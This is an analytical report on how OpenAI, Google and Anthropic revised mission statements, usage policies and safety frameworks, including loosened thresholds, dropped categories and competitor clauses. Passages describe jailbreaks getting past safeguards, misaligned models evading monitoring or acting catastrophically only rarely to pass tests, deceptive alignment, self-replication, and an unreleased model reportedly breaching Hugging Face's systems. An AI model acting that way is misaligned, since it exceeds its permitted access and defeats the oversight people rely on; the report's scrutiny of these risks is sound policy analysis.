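OpenAI has written down the mission that now governs its directors' safety decisions in several places, and the words have not always matched.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns, website and certificate

The wording changed most in the annual tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, where nonprofits are asked to describe their mission briefly. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the answers from 2016 to 2024.

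| Tax year | Main aim | Safety | Money and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole" | Help the world build safe AI | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; will share plans openly |
| 2018 | As before | As before | Still unconstrained; the promise to share plans is gone |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | OpenAI itself will develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI | Still unconstrained |
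| 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021 | Still unconstrained |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No mention | No mention |

OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022 and kept it for only two returns. Fortune reported incorrectly that the word had been in every filing before the latest one. All eight returns before 2024 did mention safe AI in some form, so the last revision removed a reference to safety that had always been there.

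The dates of these filings are awkward for OpenAI. When Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) on November 13, 2024, Delaware was already reviewing the company's plan to restructure, but the form still described a mission free of any need for financial return. He signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), which states the mission in a single sentence, on November 17, 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization.

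There is an innocent explanation, though. The 2024 return brought the tax wording into line with words OpenAI had used elsewhere for years. The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, already gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without "safely", although its next sentence promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI (2024) stated the mission the same way when it argued for a new structure, and so does the OpenAI Foundation on its site.

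OpenAI's statement of purpose has the most legal force in its certificates of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the nonprofit's articles, which give its charitable purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than advancing "the private gain of any person". When OpenAI recapitalized, its agreement with the California Attorney General kept that wording and extended it to the company. The statement in the nonprofit's tax return also has some legal force because, as Willison points out, the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption.

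Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, argues on the website of The Fletcher School that the deletion of "safely" matters. He notes that it coincided with OpenAI's turn towards profit, and that the company faces lawsuits alleging psychological manipulation and wrongful death. The deletion may show what OpenAI wanted to emphasise, but it has little effect on the rules, since the word was missing from the purpose that binds the directors. Delaware's attorney general also reads safety into that purpose. Delaware News (2025) describes the mission as "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

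The deleted phrase about financial return was arguably the bigger loss, though the public had lost its substance in 2019, when OpenAI took on investors. The phrase described an organisation without investors, but it remained in OpenAI's tax returns for five more years of filings. Removing it made the return more accurate.

### The promise to stop competing

The 2018 Charter makes a much more specific commitment. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

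OpenAI has promised to help a rival win, which few companies have done. The promise is also one of the few parts of its stated purpose that could require it to do something it would otherwise never do.

Whether the Charter's trigger is met could depend on a small difference between two guesses, both made by the company that would have to give up its business. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so OpenAI would have to estimate the odds of a rival building that within two years. If OpenAI put its own chance at 70 percent and the rival's at 60, the rival would pass the numerical test. But the clause covers only a project that comes close "before we do", and OpenAI would still expect to get there first. If the two estimates were reversed, OpenAI would have to stop competing.

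OpenAI also decides whether a rival is safety-conscious. Anthropic is an obvious candidate. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. It also reports that in the same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of racing towards superintelligence. OpenAI could cite Amodei's commitment as a reason to help Anthropic, or Coxon's accusation as a reason to keep competing.

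So the trigger could have been met, but only if OpenAI agreed that it had been. Outsiders have no measurement that would show it was met, and the phrase "a typical triggering condition might be" lets OpenAI choose another test.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, word for word, as the company's agreement with California requires. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. The group welcomed it as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but added that the clause would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in the company's certificate, which OpenAI has not done. California's agreement describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". A state lawyer could argue that ignoring the clause would therefore breach the agreement, though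 the duty the agreement plainly imposes is to publish the Charter.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders have started to work from different principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter's promise to stop and help a competitor. Altman didn't withdraw the Charter or say that the new principles replaced it, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting the end of that promise. But in June, OpenAI (2026) said in a public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work.

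The passage on resilience comes closest to the old clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the Charter in one way, since it could apply when no single rival is ahead. But it is a forecast that specifies no trigger for collaboration and would not require OpenAI to stop competing.

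In the September 2026 interview that Oreskovic reports, Altman said he expected the leading companies to agree on a joint approach to safety, and that egos and "incentives for profit" must not get in the way. He also said that OpenAI could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on understanding and controlling its models. That fits the worry behind the 2018 clause, but the remedy is different. In a joint slowdown, every company keeps its models, customers and relative position, whereas under the Charter OpenAI would put its staff and computers to work for someone else.

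OpenAI's tone had shifted again by November 30, when Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI had treated competition in late-stage AGI development as a danger.

The newer view is defensible. A promise to join the leader makes sense if a single careful project is humanity's best hope, but keeping it would combine two of the world's most powerful AI developers, perhaps without any public say. Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should hold it. Someone who believes that should be reluctant to merge the two leading developers.

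OpenAI has not made this case against the clause. Altman promised in April to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the company no longer thinks that it should ever stand aside, one of those principles has changed. In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that it still held to the promise to stand aside and to describe any preparations for keeping it.

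Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the promise, because nobody can show that its condition has been met. The evidence that OpenAI's practice has moved away from the promise is indirect: a new list of principles without the clause, public praise for competition, and a watchdog that still has to ask whether any plan exists. OpenAI seems to be drifting from the Charter, and the attorneys general may have made this more likely, since OpenAI can no longer quietly take the Charter down but can leave it up and work from something else.

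### Two prohibitions that the companies deleted

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from using its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The version it published that day removed the general ban on military use but prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept, a news site, reported the change two days later.

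OpenAI said it wanted a few universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It soon added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason is more convincing. The ban was only two words on a list, so OpenAI could have kept it in a shorter, easily remembered policy if it had still wanted it.

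The new text permits things the old one forbade. An army supply office that used ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries would have broken the old policy, but it would not be causing harm as the new policy uses the term. OpenAI now has to judge what counts as harm, whereas before it only had to decide whether the customer's use was military. But even the old ban was weaker than it looked, because a usage policy governs customers and the company that writes it can make exceptions.

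OpenAI then took on military work. It announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on counter-drone systems in December 2024, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Its dealings with the Pentagon had drawn criticism by April 2026, and The Decoder interpreted Altman's new principles as partly a response to that criticism. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

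Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. One section listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

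On February 4, 2025, Google removed that section. The revised principles instead commit the company to human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

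That argument addresses weapons, but it is harder to see why it required Google to drop its surveillance pledge, which already allowed any surveillance that met international norms. The replacement still excludes some weapons and some kinds of surveillance, because they violate international law. But international law permits many weapons that the old text barred Google from building.

Google won its own Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI service for its staff. Neither is clearly a weapon under the 2018 principles, and Google might have accepted both while those principles were in force. The deletion widened what Google may do, but the best-known contracts that followed don't prove that Google has yet done anything the old principles prohibited.

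Both companies kept a document's title but replaced a flat prohibition in it with a standard that they interpret themselves. That is hollowing in the sense used here, whatever one thinks of military work. Many people believe that democratic governments should have good AI, and on that view the old bans were mistakes. Readers could compare the old and new texts and date the change, as The Intercept did within two days, but they can't do this with the Charter.

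### Whether such wording binds anyone

Someone could object that these changes matter little because broad purposes never bound anyone. OpenAI's record supports the objection. In December 2024, it cited its mission as the reason to consider a structure in which the nonprofit would lose control. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would keep control, and described its changes over nearly a decade as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". OpenAI used the same mission to support both positions, so the mission did not determine whether the nonprofit would keep control.

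At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that no contract governed his donations and said he had relied on the corporate charter and his understanding of the founding mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, argued in her closing statement that Musk therefore had no charitable trust to enforce, Michigan Public reported.

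It is also hard to say when someone has betrayed a vague purpose, whereas a donor who relied on a specific promise, such as "no outside investors", would know when it was broken. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it set up the for-profit business. The disagreement was central to whether Musk had sued in time, and he lost on it.

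A statement of purpose can matter when someone with power acts on it. Both attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was a charity with a stated purpose, which they had a duty to protect. An ordinary start-up with the same statement on its website would not have had to explain itself to them. Without their bargaining, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the business. Judge Gonzalez Rogers also took the claims seriously enough to let a jury hear them. The Daily Journal reports that she twice refused to end the case early over the time limit for suing, because the two sides disputed the facts.

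Staff rely on these texts as well. A former member of OpenAI's safety team testified that she had watched the company drift from its mission of developing AGI safely (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*). Google's employees got a list of prohibitions in 2018 by refusing to go along with a project, but they could not stop the company from dropping it seven years later. Pressure from staff is therefore a less dependable safeguard than a state official with a signed agreement.

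The sceptics are right that wording means little by itself, but it matters when an official can enforce it. The loss of "safely" from OpenAI's tax return is therefore less important than the headlines suggested. The stop-and-assist clause deserves more attention than it has received, because two attorneys general asked for the Charter by name. The clause would be stronger still in the company's certificate of incorporation. Tech Policy Press published a similar proposal for OpenAI to define in that certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. OpenAI could then change the definition only through a formal amendment, and anyone could compare the old and new versions.

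## Moving thresholds and dropping risk categories

Safety frameworks are more exact than mission statements, so it is easier to tell when a revision has changed what a company may do. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced its first framework, which dated from December 2023. The second edition, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), loosened some rules and tightened others. Critics overlooked some of the changes, and some are missing from OpenAI's own change log.

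| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at medium or lower with safeguards on | At High, only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Further development | Only at high or lower with safeguards on | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Dangers with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
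| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective computing power | At a chosen point, if forecasts suggest severe risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | "Deprioritized" |

### The rule for releasing a model

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, although it had earlier said it would release nothing above medium risk. This overstates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's risk score with safeguards in place. OpenAI suggested at the time that restricting a model to trusted customers might be enough to lower that score.

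In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz first calls the new rule "a rather large retreat". He then decides it is "not a functional change", because in both editions OpenAI responds to High risk by adding safeguards until the risk goes away. His second judgement is closer to the truth, but OpenAI also changed how it decides whether the risk has gone away.

The old method was to repeat the capability tests with safeguards on. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, explains that the second score will look good because safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question. But a determined user can still get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into answering.

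Suppose a model without safeguards correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about making a biological weapon. With safeguards on, it answers two and refuses the rest, so its risk score drops below medium. The next day an outsider finds a jailbreak that gets 75 correct answers. OpenAI promised in 2023 to look for the worst known case, so a careful tester might have tried jailbreaks before scoring the model, but the rule did not clearly require it.

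Under the 2025 procedure, OpenAI lists the ways people could use the model to cause severe harm and matches safeguards to each. It then measures how well each safeguard works, for instance by how much effort experts need to find a jailbreak and how fast staff fix it. Staff put the results in a Safeguards Report with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether that risk is small enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

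This is a better way to find out whether safeguards work, but OpenAI doesn't say how well they have to work. It sets a target for each safeguard case by case and publishes none of them in the framework. A reader can't tell, for example, whether a safeguard is good enough if experts need forty hours to find a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman complains that "sufficiently minimize" could equally be the standard for any level of danger, which gives the reader little idea of what High safeguards are.

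The new rule is also looser in at least one case. A model that still answers dangerous questions with its safeguards on would have failed in 2023, even if OpenAI monitored for misuse and banned the people responsible, because such monitoring doesn't change a test score. In 2025 OpenAI listed monitoring as one of three grounds on which it could judge misuse under control, and a single ground can be enough.

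OpenAI explained that it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This explanation is odd, because medium had been the clear pass mark for release. OpenAI replaced a poor test with a better one but didn't publish a pass mark for it, so an outsider would now find it much harder to show that a release had broken the rule.

### Where High and Critical begin

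The thresholds moved in both directions. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI removed one of the three ways a model could qualify as Critical. In 2023, a model was Critical if it enabled *anyone* to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The 2025 edition keeps only the other two, which are helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat and carrying out the whole production process without human help.

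If a model could guide an untrained person through making a known nerve agent, the first edition required OpenAI to bring the risk down to high before developing the model any further. Under the second edition, the same model only reaches High, so OpenAI can keep developing it behind stronger security. On this point OpenAI weakened its thresholds, although Mowshowitz thought it had strengthened them.

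OpenAI now measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one before it, find a small improvement every time and never reach the threshold. But it is unclear how many novices a model has to help. Stein-Perlman is right that the wording would fit a model that enables one novice in ten thousand as well as one that enables them all.

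OpenAI made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier for a model to reach, which makes the commitment stricter. The first edition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", a test that perhaps no model could pass. The second requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it described the model in nearly those terms. Both editions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal, so Astra might have qualified anyway. But the old wording would have made it easier for OpenAI to argue that it had not.

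OpenAI loosened its critical threshold most for AI that does AI research. In 2023, a model reached that threshold if it could conduct such research fully autonomously, and OpenAI gave the example of finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. The 2025 edition requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. A model could do what the 2023 example describes well before it met either condition.

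For the speed test, OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models every four weeks. Mowshowitz calculates that if "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations before it could confirm that the first had crossed the threshold, and probably more, since each would speed up the next. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and presumably hopes to notice the superhuman researcher first, but that earlier signal is itself a very capable system.

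The High threshold for self-improvement is more reasonable. A model meets it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Stein-Perlman thinks models below that line are not frightening. Mowshowitz asks why the comparison starts in 2024 when the one for biology starts in 2021, and suspects that OpenAI would already have been close to the threshold if it had used the earlier date. The only specific requirement at this level is better security against theft.

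### Persuasion, nuclear weapons and self-replication

OpenAI introduced five criteria in 2025 for deciding which dangers get thresholds at all. A capability must meet every one of them:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
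4. *Net new*: nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

OpenAI credits a framework published by Meta, the owner of Facebook, as part of the inspiration for its new criteria. Persuasion did not meet them, and OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. In the first edition, a model was rated high in persuasion if its content could match that of a "country-wide change agent", someone able to change the course of a national election. It was rated critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

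OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for tracing the origin of online content.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which it failed. Mowshowitz could find only one that it might fail, the fifth, because a propaganda campaign takes time to work and people can respond to it. He accepts in general that a company can leave out a harm that it can deal with after it starts. But he argues that persuasion may remove people's wish to deal with it, because people a model has persuaded will see nothing to correct.

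An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn gave a different reason, that persuasion is hard to measure before a model's release. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, and Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states.

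The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a good argument for dropping the category when the concern is ordinary propaganda, because OpenAI can learn more from watching real campaigns than from laboratory tests. It is a weaker argument for dropping the old critical level. Monitoring only helps if people notice the harm and want to stop it, and a model that could convince almost anyone of anything might stop them from doing either. OpenAI could have kept that level, or treated persuasion like other dangers it did not yet know how to measure.

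The 2023 text barred OpenAI from releasing a model that could swing a national election unless safeguards reduced the risk. The 2025 framework has no rule about such a model. The usage policies that replaced the old rule mostly restrict customers, and monitoring begins after release. This change fits this report's definition of hollowing, although OpenAI announced it and some independent experts agreed with it.

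OpenAI moved other dangers, including nuclear and radiological weapons, to a new list of research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It reasoned that much of the expertise needed to build these weapons is classified, that the materials are very hard to get, and that nobody outside government can study the threat fully. It still tests whether its models refuse requests for help with these weapons. Even Mowshowitz was content with this change, which seems to have removed little protection.

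The reclassification of autonomous replication matters more. The 2023 edition rated a model critical if it could survive and copy itself on the open internet with little human instruction, so OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. The 2025 edition lists only one potential response to discovering this ability, which is to make replication a tracked category. The discovery would therefore lead OpenAI to revise the framework instead of restricting work on the model.

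OpenAI said its account of how replication could cause harm was not mature enough. Mowshowitz replied that the ability itself was arriving quickly, and cited RepliBench, a set of tests for it released the same week. He suggested keeping the old definition of critical and judging informally whether models met it until better tests existed. That would have been little burden on OpenAI unless it expected to reach the threshold soon.

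The first edition also told staff to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on its list. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI dropped this instruction, because he thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. But Mowshowitz considers unknown unknowns the most important kind of danger, because a sufficiently capable system may do harm in ways its developers failed to imagine. OpenAI still promises to review its list of tracked categories periodically, which keeps part of the old idea.

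### What OpenAI added, and what its change log left out

The first edition dealt almost entirely with people who misuse a model. It had a single sentence on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second edition requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, because such a model might otherwise get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control all the other risks. The framework now also covers powerful agents that OpenAI never plans to release.

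Stein-Perlman thinks this is much better than the old sentence, but he doubts that the evidence OpenAI proposes to accept would be enough. OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that a model, or earlier models, behaved well in tests. A model that meant to cause harm could do so very rarely and would probably pass.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action once in every 100,000 tasks. Testers who watch it do 10,000 tasks have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. If customers give it ten million tasks, it will take about a hundred such actions. OpenAI also lists stronger safeguards, such as human approval of a model's actions and limits on its access, but does not require any particular combination.

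Events in 2026 suggested that OpenAI had added the right kind of rule but made it too narrow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and that it would extend the framework across training as well as deployment.

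The 2025 edition came with a twelve-point change log. It lists the removal of persuasion as a risk category and the end of regular safety drills, and it describes the old method of re-running capability tests as "flawed". Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on the log, and a comparison of the two editions supports his warning.

In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its test results and safeguards. It now seeks outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants it. The change log omits this change, the removal of "unknown unknowns", and the end of testing after each doubling of computing power. The change in testing is understandable, because OpenAI had found that models could gain new abilities without much additional training, which makes computing power a poor signal, but OpenAI could have given that reason in the log.

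Some of the unlisted changes affect who holds power. Leadership still appoints the Safety Advisory Group, but the 2025 text no longer requires it to consult the board, as the 2023 text did. The 2025 text also omits the monthly risk report that the Preparedness team was to send to the board. The board can still demand information and reverse decisions, but it has to know about a problem before it can use these powers.

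Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another omission. OpenAI had promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. It now promises to test a version that rarely refuses requests, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do before publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The change log describes this as "more detail". Adler told his followers that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

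According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had never carried out the fine-tuned tests or the audits. He calls the new text on outside review "weaker but more honest". If he is right, OpenAI had already emptied these promises by neglect, which is drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, and the revision brought the text into line with the practice. But the revision also made OpenAI harder to hold to account, because in 2024 a critic could point to the audit promise and ask where the audits were.

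The timing of the whole revision can be read in two ways. OpenAI published it just before releasing a new model, o3, and wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to risks just as their models approached them. But OpenAI said none of its existing models posed severe risks even without safeguards, so no failed test was holding up a release. A company that will soon need safeguards also has a good reason to write down how it will check them.

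### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, it committed to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. The promise mattered because a company that writes its safeguards after building a dangerous model will be tempted to write ones it can already meet.

Anthropic changed its promise to define ASL-4 when it reorganised the policy in October 2024. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company says it will describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trains or deploys a model that reaches that threshold. The deadline for defining ASL-4 therefore moved from the arrival of ASL-3 to the arrival of ASL-4.

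On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, the first of its models to need it. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic should have defined ASL-4 by then, but it had done only part of the work. Version 2.2 describes a higher threshold for weapons and another for AI research, and says that ASL-4 security would have to protect against theft by states. But it leaves the content of the ASL-4 safeguards for the weapons threshold to "a future update".

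Anthropic's change is easier to defend than OpenAI's similar gap at the Critical level, because Anthropic was not about to cross the next threshold. Writing safeguards two levels ahead would also have involved much guesswork. But Anthropic knew this when it made the promise, and the purpose was to guess early and correct the guesses later. The new deadline allows Anthropic to draft the safeguards at the last minute, which the old one was meant to prevent.

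The same reorganisation relaxed the testing schedule. The first policy called for new tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, while version 2.2 allows six months between rounds. Anthropic had also demoted autonomous replication, half a year before OpenAI did. An early sign of autonomy had been one of the triggers for ASL-3, but in version 2.2 it is a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy then calls for Anthropic to run further tests, publish an update and aim to be close to ASL-3 security.

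Some provisions in these versions are no looser than before. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to show that a model is well below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed. Under this rule, the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. A developer that waited for proof of danger could have released the same model with weaker safeguards. Before Anthropic relies on a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, the policy also requires a written case explaining how the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals.

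Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights or who can request it. The earlier version had covered employees in general, except those working for a state that had specifically targeted the company.

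There is a case for the narrower standard. An employee with legitimate access is one of the hardest attackers to stop, and ASL-3 is mainly meant to keep weights away from criminals and other groups without state backing. Anthropic may have thought that the old wording required more than the company had intended. It also published the new version, so anyone could compare the two.

The timing still counts heavily against it. If Anthropic's security had already met the old standard, the company had little reason to narrow that standard in the week before a release that depended on it. The old text would have barred Anthropic from releasing an ASL-3 model without protection against these insiders. The new text allowed it, without requiring equally strong protection in exchange. Of the three companies' threshold changes, this one is the most like that of the imaginary Halden, which rewrote its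 rule between a failed test and a launch. The main difference is that there is no public record of Anthropic failing anything.

### Google DeepMind, and the return of manipulation

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The second edition appeared on February 4, 2025, the same day Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. It added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, and removed the separate level for autonomy.

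Within about six months, all three companies had stopped treating autonomous replication as an ability that triggers safeguards by itself. Each could defend the change by saying that it had found a more precise way to handle the danger, through AI research or deception, and by pointing to the other two companies. Scheppele's warning about borrowed rules applies to that second defense. Google added a new section on deception when it made the change, whereas OpenAI left both replication and the undermining of safeguards as research topics.

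In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to the third edition of its framework. The level covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google's decision shows that a large developer could include manipulation in its safety framework, and that OpenAI could have kept its category. It does not prove that anyone can measure the danger well, and Anthropic had left persuasion out of version 2.2 of its policy because it did not think the capability was well enough understood.

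OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, as a risk again, but only in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the narrower framework it keeps for its legal duties in California and the European Union. This framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of the framework that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

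In the new document, OpenAI once again has a category for models that manipulate people, but it has not set a level of ability at which it would have to withhold such a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its work on manipulation exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may be the best response.

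## Conditions tied to what competitors do

A developer can loosen its framework while keeping every threshold and safeguard in it, by adding a clause that relaxes the safeguards when a rival is less careful. Anthropic has had such a clause since 2023 and rewrote it in 2024 and 2026. OpenAI added one in April 2025. The clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk that already exists from others.

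### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could loosen its rules in response to someone else's conduct only in a "situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping it. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case publicly as far as it could. *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of company policies with government guidance, called this a "narrow case".

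In a footnote about ordinary rivals, Anthropic said it might move a model to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count other companies' language models as part of that change, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one too.

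In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency with a much more ordinary situation. The new clause, a footnote, applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

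Suppose an American competitor is two months from releasing a weakly protected model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The 2023 text would not have let Anthropic relax its own safeguards for this reason, because the competitor is not a rogue state and nobody expects an imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 text would, and it replaces the requirement to consult the government before acting with a requirement to lobby it.

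Anthropic's change log for that version describes eleven "most notable changes" and omits this one. Anthropic repeated the clause word for word in version 2.2, in May 2025. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms this was layering, since the safeguards stayed in the text while the exception to them grew. It also fits the definition of hollowing, because lobbying and a public acknowledgement don't protect anyone from a poorly guarded model.

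The footnote gave Anthropic no new power, since its board could always amend the policy. But in 2023 Anthropic had told the public that a rival's carelessness was not a good enough reason to relax the policy, and in 2024 it said the reverse. The rest of the policy limited the footnote's effect. Anthropic still measured a model's help with weapons against the online resources of 2023, so a rival's new model could reduce the safeguards Anthropic required but could not make Anthropic's own model count as less dangerous.

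Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They add that many people read the commitments as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct that reading.

Anthropic reversed the clause in February 2026, in the same revision that ended its pause commitment. An appendix now lists three situations in which competitors' conduct would make Anthropic more careful. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

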